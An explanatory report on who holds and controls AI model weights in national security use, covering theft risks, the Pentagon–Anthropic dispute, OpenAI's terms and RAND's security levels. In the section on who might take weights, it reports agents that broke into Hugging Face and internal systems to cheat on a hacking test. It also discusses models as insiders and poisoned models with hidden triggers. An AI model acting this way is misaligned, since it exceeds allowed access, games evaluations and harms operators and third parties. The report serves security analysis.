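# Custody of model weights and chain-of-control rules for national security AI

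## What are model weights, and what does custody of them involve?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and software agents, processes its input through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, again and again, using trillions of words of example text, until the model predicts well. The trained model's abilities, such as translating Persian or finding flaws in software, depend on these weights. The weights are stored as an ordinary file, and anyone with a working copy can run the model without its maker's permission.

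Governments now use such models in military and intelligence work, so keeping the file safe is a matter of national security. Custody means being responsible for where every copy of the weights is, who can access it and how it is disposed of. The chain of control is the record of who could run, alter, copy or withdraw the model at each moment, and on whose authority. Neither has settled rules yet. The obvious models to borrow from are the two-person rule, under which nobody may perform a sensitive act alone; the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their uranium and plutonium; and the five security levels that RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed for AI companies. The first two were developed for objects that cannot act, whereas an AI model working as an agent can operate a computer and perhaps copy itself, so it is unclear how much of the borrowed practice would still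 work.

### The file, and what it takes to run it

The makers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, so the best current figure comes from an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers, for most purposes the same thing as weights), according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing power, measured the files at 1.56 terabytes. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the model would take 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot stores most of the weights this way but keeps parts of the network at higher precision, which accounts for much of the difference. At sixteen bits per weight, the model would take 5.6 terabytes, which would still fit on one large consumer hard drive.

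RAND says this bulk helps defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying terabytes is trivial for someone with unthrottled access, so size protects the weights only where somebody limits or watches the outgoing traffic. A file the size of K3 takes about 21 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second and a day and a half at 100 megabits per second.

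According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two other things, the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the plan of which operations happen in which order. It is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a skilled person might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. In practice, a thief also needs a few smaller items. Before K3's release, the hosting company Northflank listed what running it would take, including configuration files, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the numbered pieces the model reads) and serving software that supports K3's design.

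The main obstacle to using a model's weights is hardware. K3 fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators to serve it efficiently, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. Most hobbyists can't get that much hardware, but a firm, a state or a criminal group with stolen cloud accounts easily could. Running a model is also cheap compared with making it. RAND's 2024 figures include reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to generate roughly 750 words. These prices are dated, but someone who steals the weights still avoids the cost of training.

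### Why theft is worse than misuse

Most people who use a closed model never have access to its weights. They send requests to the maker's servers and get answers back. Someone who abuses the model this way can do real damage, but the maker can log the requests, train the model to refuse them, close the account and block whatever trick worked. These measures all depend on the model running on machines the maker controls.

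Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can use and change the model outside the developer's control. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes how a malicious user can retrain an open-weight model on harmful examples, delete the code that filters requests, or undo the safety training. Nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but a determined user will find it elsewhere, and the developer cannot make holders install a fix. Stolen closed weights carry the same risks with a more capable model, and the thief has no reputation or licence to lose. Having one model's weights can also help an attacker find weaknesses in similar models that remain closed.

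Some safeguards stay with the weights even if they are stolen. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. This is of little use for a model that is meant to have a dangerous skill, such as one that an agency trains to break into networks. The value of secrecy also declines with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and RAND notes that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. A rival willing to wait may therefore get a comparable model for free. The value of custody depends on how much harm a rival or a criminal could do with the weights before comparable models become public.

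A company can take a model's abilities without stealing the weights file by training its own model on the other model's outputs, which is called distillation. Three US agencies warned of large-scale distillation in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation of the model and leaves the original weights where they were.

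### The life of a copy

Custody of model weights involves more than guarding one file in one place. The example below follows a hypothetical company's model, similar in size to K3, from the start of training.

During training, thousands of chips each hold a slice of the weights, with the slices duplicated across groups of chips. The system saves a snapshot to disk at regular intervals so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. A run of several months can leave hundreds of these snapshots. The late ones are nearly as capable as the finished model, and they are often larger because they also contain data the training algorithm needs to resume.

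After the finished weights go into storage, people start making versions of them. One team compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, another fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) for programming, and a third gives testers a version without safeguards. Each version is a file with different contents, so a search for exact copies of the original will miss it.

Serving the model multiplies the copies again, because every group of chips that answers requests needs the full weights in memory, and usually on a nearby disk as well. If the company serves the model on 10,000 accelerators in groups of 64, about 156 copies are in memory at once, probably across several data centres and perhaps in buildings it doesn't own. More copies need not mean that more people can read the weights. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so a company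 can limit nearly everyone to a restrictive interface.

Then the model goes to a customer or a hosting company, and its copies fall under other people's habits. Two break-ins at Fireworks AI, an American startup that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, show how long the chain can get. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks kept development machines with an outside cloud provider. Criminals attacked that provider on 23 October 2026, and a day later they used it to reach Fireworks' machines and customer data. A customer who had vetted Fireworks carefully might never have heard of the provider. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, heard of an incident on 2 November, cut the connection and deleted its data there. On 6 November Fireworks told it that the intruders might already have accessed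 customer data. (Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, so those weights at least were no secret.)

Storage systems automatically duplicate weight files in case a disk fails, and companies keep further backups at other sites or offline. These copies tend to remain after the company decides to delete the original. Retiring a model usually means only that the company stops using it to answer requests. The weights may stay in storage for research or legal reasons, old snapshots and fine-tuned versions stay with the teams that made them, and discarded drives leave the building with whatever data is still on them.

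### Custody of the file, control of the model

Holding the file and deciding what happens to the model are separate powers, and they often belong to different parties. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use to models with everything public. Sorting some common arrangements by who holds what gives this picture:

| Arrangement | Who holds the file | Who can alter the model | Who can withdraw it |
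|---|---|---|---|
| Use through the maker's interface | The maker | The maker | The maker |
| Fine-tuning through that interface | The maker | The maker, and the customer within limits | The maker |
| Maker's model in a cloud company's data centre | The cloud company | Usually the maker, by contract | Usually the maker, by contract |
| Open-weight release | Everyone who downloaded it | Every holder, for their own copy | Nobody |
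| Theft | The maker and the thief | Each, for their own copy | Nobody, for the thief's copy |

A customer who fine-tunes a model through an interface changes how it behaves without ever possessing it. Someone can also possess a model's weights while a licence restricts how they use them. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but according to Thunder Compute, another cloud company, its licence requires an organisation with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before selling K3 as a hosted service, and a product with over 100 million monthly users must display K3's name prominently. A stricter contract could forbid the holder from altering the weights at all. These limits are legal and do not stop the file from running for someone who ignores them.

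A vendor can enforce its terms by technical means. If the weights on a customer's servers are encrypted and the vendor keeps the key, the vendor decides whether the model runs. Good custody therefore does not guarantee a ministry of defence control of a model. The ministry can guard its copy perfectly and still find that a supplier can change or stop a model its officers rely on.

### Who might take the weights

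The familiar danger is theft by outsiders, whom RAND sorts into five grades, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. AI Frontiers describes the upper end as organisations of a thousand or more people who can spend years on one target. Their hackers probe the network while others tamper with hardware before delivery, or study a data centre's power use and radio emissions for clues about the models inside.

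They also recruit insiders, people who already have legitimate access. An insider may be a spy, someone with a grievance or a need for money, or an enthusiast who thinks the model ought to be public. Locks and firewalls do little to stop insiders, who are authorized to get past them. Anne Neuberger, who became chief risk officer of the US National Security Agency after Edward Snowden's disclosures, told AI Frontiers that the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats", and it began to treat every employee as a possible risk.

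The model itself is the newest of the three. A model that works as an agent has accounts, passwords and permission to run code, often on the network that holds its own weights, so it is both an insider and the thing in custody. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which security work would be most worth the effort, and the study of AI systems that attack their own hosts came fifth. Such attacks are no longer hypothetical. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they went after their own weights, but they did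 obtain credentials, which a thief of weights would want first.

### The public record of losses

By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model whose weights had leaked irretrievably, and of a second, debatable case. The first was LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, which appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. In both cases, the developer had deliberately shared the weights, and they leaked through people it had little means to supervise, apparently without a break-in.

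That probably explains how Bengio and colleagues could write that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances of weight *theft*. They mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email, and they treat leaks as a separate route. The distinction hardly matters for custody, since a leaked file can't be recalled any more than a stolen one can.

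The Fireworks break-ins have since changed the record a little. In November 2026 the company said that for a limited set of accounts the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Taiwanese account, by 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, says more explicitly that the intruders accessed incomplete model weights. Claims Journal ties the models to a first intrusion in early October, whereas Greig links the loss of datasets and "other AI-related data" to the attack through the cloud provider later that month. "Incomplete" might mean half-trained models or fragments of finished ones, and access does not prove that anyone took a usable copy.

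Criminals have reached some customers' partial weights at a hosting company. No public report as of early December 2026 confirms that anyone has stolen a complete frontier model from the company that trained it. That is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that had stolen a leading model would have every reason to keep quiet. Even a company that is looking for a breach can get it wrong. In October, Fireworks first said that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, and it took about a month to correct that statement.

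## Who holds the weights of AI used for national security?

A government that wants to use a leading AI model needs access to weights that a private company made. It can send requests to a commercial service, have a contractor run the model in a data centre cleared for secret work, or put a copy on its own machine. American agencies have done all three. The choice matters most when the government and the company are in dispute, as the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, were in February 2026.

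### Who can do what to a running model

Control of a running model depends on who decides when to replace it with a new version, who sets its safeguards, who sees users' requests and who can switch it off. In the table below, the row on Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, rests mainly on undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The row on OpenAI rests on the company's own account in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's current name for itself. The first and last rows are inferences from how such systems normally work.

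| Arrangement | Reads the weights | Updates the model | Changes safeguards | Sees usage | Switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own cloud | Vendor, and any company it rents machines from | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, within the contract | Vendor |
| Claude Gov in a contractor's cloud | Probably the cloud operator | Anthropic supplies a new model, the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it | Anthropic, for trained behaviour, and only with a new model | The Pentagon, perhaps its contractors | The Pentagon, probably also the cloud operator |
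| OpenAI's models in a classified cloud | Unstated | Unstated for the model; OpenAI updates the filters | OpenAI | The Pentagon, and OpenAI at least in part | Unstated, but OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it |
| Copy on a government machine | The machine's administrators, unless encryption stops them | The government, using a file from the vendor | Administrators for filters, vendor for trained behaviour | The government | The government |

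The vendor of a commercial model makes most of the decisions about its safeguards, including mistaken ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the general commercial model and not Claude Gov. Anthropic and its partners had to fix the problem. The California court saw no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously, but an agency in that position can only ask the vendor to change them and wait for it to do so.

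The Pentagon gets Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands over the model. The commercial Claude has filters that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The government version has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The remaining safeguards are the behaviour trained into the weights and a usage policy that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The cloud operator's administrators could probably access the weights unless the chips keep them encrypted during use and prove it by attestation.

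### The copy at Los Alamos

The clearest public case of a closed model on a government machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft were to install o1 or another model in OpenAI's o-series, which reason step by step before they answer. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. The Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 scientists would have access.

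Los Alamos National Laboratory opened Venado in April 2024 and spent a year using it for data-heavy science. Staff quoted in the laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) said they had always planned to move it to the secure network, which the laboratory did in 2025. On 28 August, seven months after the agreement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network.

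How the file got there is less clear. Secondary accounts say the weights arrived in a briefcase, but there is no known first-hand source for this. It is believable, since even a file as big as Kimi K3's fits on one drive, and somebody normally has to carry data onto a network that is cut off from the internet. It would be more useful for custody to know who signed for the drive, whether OpenAI encrypted the weights, who held the key and what happened to the drive afterwards, but none of that seems to be public.

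With the copy on an isolated machine, OpenAI could not monitor requests or change filters remotely, and each newer model would require another delivery. The laboratory would decide who logs in and could shut the machine down. OpenAI may still have rights under the contract, perhaps including the right to have the copy returned or deleted. The 15,000 scientists matter less to custody than their number suggests, because they can use the model without being able to open its files. The machine's administrators need the most careful vetting.

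### What the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that kill without a human decision.

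In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include an any-lawful-use clause.

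Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

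Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal papers followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Michael took this as a demand for an approval role in military operations, while the California court treated it as an offer to make exceptions. Under either reading, an officer who needed an exception during an operation would have to call the company, which would place the company in the chain of control.

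### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. They also said that to update Claude, Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test on prompts that resemble real work before the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it.

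The government produced no evidence against any of this, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model, one with harmful behaviour already trained in, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

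The government's final argument, that a vendor could build unwanted behaviour into the weights before delivery, is harder to answer than the one about interference in mid-operation. A customer can prevent such interference by holding the weights on machines the vendor cannot reach, but this does not remove anything the vendor has already built in. Testing helps, and the government offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. But a test covers only the prompts people thought to try, and engineers cannot read weights as they read source code, so a behaviour with a rare trigger might go undetected. This risk applies to models from any vendor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only difference.

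### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute behind the designation concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as applying to covert acts, not to an open disagreement about contract terms.

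The government's conduct also weakened its case. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI elsewhere.

Hegseth had also issued a second designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Anthropic challenged separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude in its information systems, by the Pentagon or its contractors, presented a national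 security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's view that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job.

The rulings can formally coexist, but they are hard to reconcile in substance. The government had told the appeals court in early September that they could coexist, calling the designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But if the undisputed facts in the California case are right, Anthropic can influence the Pentagon's Claude only through what it trains into a model before delivery, which is an influence every vendor has. The courts seem to differ mainly over how far a judge should second-guess a Secretary who says he no longer trusts a supplier.

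The appeals court had already leaned towards deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, the court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the September majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

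On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

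### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it still kept Anthropic's two restrictions, in its own wording, and added a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

Anthropic had relied on a contract to enforce its restrictions. OpenAI also has a contract but relies more on technical control. Its models run only in a cloud, never on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the software around the model that checks how people use it, and can change it at its own discretion. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the users, and safety researchers are also involved. The company does not say whose cloud it is or who else can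 access the weights.

By this account, OpenAI has far more influence over a deployed model than Anthropic ever had, yet the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's contract on the same day. The Pentagon's main concern was therefore more likely who has the final say over lawful uses than whether a vendor could interfere, and OpenAI was willing to tie its restrictions to existing law.

Those restrictions are also looser than OpenAI's summary suggests. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon dropped that requirement, the clause might no longer forbid anything. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published extract dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023, but the quoted clause has no date. OpenAI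 also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That seems right for a drone whose radio link is jammed, but less obvious for one with a good connection.

The surveillance terms are firmer. On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

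OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also says other companies, which it does not name, have weakened their guardrails for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that some of them asked for less than Anthropic did.

### Should the government have its own copy?

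The best argument for a government copy is continuity. If a vendor goes bankrupt, changes its terms or loses a data centre, a static model on a government machine will keep running. Replacing a model that people depend on is slow, judging by the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. A copy on an isolated network also keeps the vendor from seeing users' questions, which can reveal what an agency is working on.

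The other attraction is independence from the vendor. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, criticises Judge Lin for discounting the uncertainty commanders face when a vendor they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. Some critics of the designation accept part of this argument. Lawfare, a legal publication, thought the designation went beyond what the statute allows, but still found Claude's "vendor reliability issues" concerning from the government's perspective.

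Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's lawyer's reply that the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs. That works when other models are as good and the government has time to switch. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened to compel its supply, so he may not have thought the alternatives were equal. A government copy of the weights would not make the Pentagon fully independent either, because it would start going out of date on delivery and the vendor would regain its bargaining power whenever the government wanted a newer model.

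Leaving the weights with the vendor means fewer copies to guard. Each government installation adds administrators, backups and old drives at another site, and a security lapse at one site is enough to leak the weights. Safeguards also work better where the vendor can maintain them. The vendor can fix a filter on its own servers within a day, but the same fix may take months to reach an isolated machine.

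A vendor might also notice or refuse misuse that nobody inside the government would stop. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, asked the appeals court to let them support Anthropic's side. But Anthropic was a weak check because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its real power was to refuse to sign. OpenAI's arrangement could catch more misuse if OpenAI is willing to confront a very large customer. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and that fear will not encourage vendors to object. A company that can block unlawful uses can also block lawful ones, even though its executives are not elected.

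These arguments concern different powers, and one party does not have to hold all of them. If soldiers' lives depend on a model from minute to minute, the government should hold a running copy and control when it is shut off, even though it must then guard another site. Most office work, such as summarising reports, can tolerate a day's interruption. The vendor's cloud is probably safer for that work, because the filters stay current and there is one fewer copy to lose.

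## What do the proposed security levels require?

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights, whether a company, a cloud operator or a weapons laboratory, has to decide how well to guard it and against whom. Perfect security probably doesn't exist, so it is more practical to rate defences by which attackers they would stop. RAND's 2024 study defines five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker with the same number. Companies and policy institutes now use these terms, sometimes loosely.

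### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six did security work for national security agencies, six came from the security industry, and the other six were independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats.

RAND compiled 38 ways to steal weights, or get closer to them, from the interviews and the published record. They range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. RAND normally included a method only if it found a real attack that had used it. It made exceptions for methods that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and for a few that several experts said states had used in secret. Some of the methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

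RAND then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. The score estimates how likely an attacker of that grade is to succeed with the method in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. Success means real progress towards the weights, even if several steps remain. The scores are roughly the middle of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

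The scores helped RAND decide which defences belong at which level. A defence against an attack method goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that method. For eight of the 38 methods, only OC4 or OC5 attackers score above 1, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore those eight.

The grades describe operations, and one organisation can run several grades of them. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks thousands of firms at random, and may reach OC3 when it concentrates on one target. The leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but save OC5 for a handful of top priorities. A company therefore needs to know how much a state wants its model, as well as how good that state's hackers are.

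The scores may be too low. RAND warned that most state operations stay secret and that capable attackers probably have methods no outsider knows about. It also assumed that the thief is a foreign state working covertly, and said that a company would find defense much harder if its own government used its intelligence services at home. The estimates also predate AI models that can hack. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A small group with such a model may be able to attempt attacks that took a large team in 2024. Defenders have the same models, so it isn't obvious who gains more.

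### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists some of what RAND adds at each level for the weights themselves.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs, encryption where practical | Not specified |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres | Not specified |
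| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Central storage, restrictive interfaces, approval by several people for sensitive access | Two |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, output caps, confidential computing | Four |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, keys that nobody can recover | Eight |

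SL2 mostly requires a company to apply ordinary good security practice everywhere. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers insiders and assumes that any attacker may already have something the company doesn't expect, such as an employee's account or an unreported software flaw. SL3 also requires researchers to work with the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. The company must set decoys for intruders, sweep its premises for hidden devices and pay an elite outside team to attack it with full access to its code.

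At SL4, the company does not rely on software or general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights. It uses specialised hardware for every connection to the outside. It also tests its employees' integrity occasionally, vets its investors and lets the security team overrule other departments. RAND expected these measures to reduce convenience and productivity far more than the lower levels do.

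Under SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. If a critical system on the isolated network fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault. Software and hardware must come from the company or an extremely reliable supplier. The model must take a constant time to answer, because variations in timing can leak information. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The hardest part was serving customers, because a public service has to be online.

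The number of layers doubles because of the attackers' resources. A state may hold many unreported software flaws, so the defender has to expect several defences to fail. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers fail independently, the attacker gets through two layers one time in four, four layers one time in 16 and eight layers one time in 256. But if one administrator's account can switch off all eight, they protect no better than a single layer. Eight looks like a rule of thumb, and the layers' independence matters more than their number.

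A model is only as safe as its least protected copy. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among its 38 attack methods and says that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. For government copies such as the one at Los Alamos, an isolated classified network may already meet many of the demands of SL4 or SL5. But if the vendor keeps the same weights at SL3, a foreign state will target the vendor's copy instead. The government's network still makes its own copy harder to tamper with, but it does little to keep the weights secret.

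### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. On either view, most of the money spent on SL4 and SL5 would be wasted.

Past breaches are evidence against the optimists. RAND lists severe ones at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. The pessimists' view is harder to assess because much of their evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts who have seen such attacks can't describe them, so others have to take their word for it. Still, even the most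 capable states rarely run OC5 operations. A defence that makes a theft slower, more expensive or easier to detect has some value even if a determined state could eventually beat it.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought restrictive interfaces could ease the trade-off between security and productivity. The experts also argued heatedly about the cost of output caps and whether they work.

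The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which mattered most, which is the most awkward disagreement for a company with a limited budget. They did overwhelmingly support sound basic infrastructure, without which a security team can't see what is happening on its own network, and confidential computing, which was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

### A draft standard for SL5

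RAND offered its levels as a guide for security teams and said they were not a complete standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to write one for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was published as version 0.1 in March 2026. Its listed contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

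The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art. They can work for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's existing spying infrastructure. At the training cost RAND reported for GPT-4, $1 billion would have paid for about a dozen such models. A state would spend that much on theft only for something it couldn't simply build. The draft's example of such a target is a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models could then speed up the development of their successors.

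This choice makes SL5 easier to design. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, and a model with no outside customers does not need the internet. The draft avoids the problem of serving the public, which RAND could not solve. The design would suit a classified government network better than a commercial chatbot.

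The proposal's goal is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only the work that has to start years ahead. It is written as additions to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and has five streams.

- **Network.** The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, and the systems that touch the weights sit in weight enclaves within it. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.
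- **Physical.** The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. These have no windows unless a safety code requires them, no wireless devices, and double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Racks in the enclaves cut radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because spies can extract information from them.
- **Machine.** AI chips must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server around them. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's processor for part of this. A chip's designers have to add such features before manufacturing starts, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will be years late.
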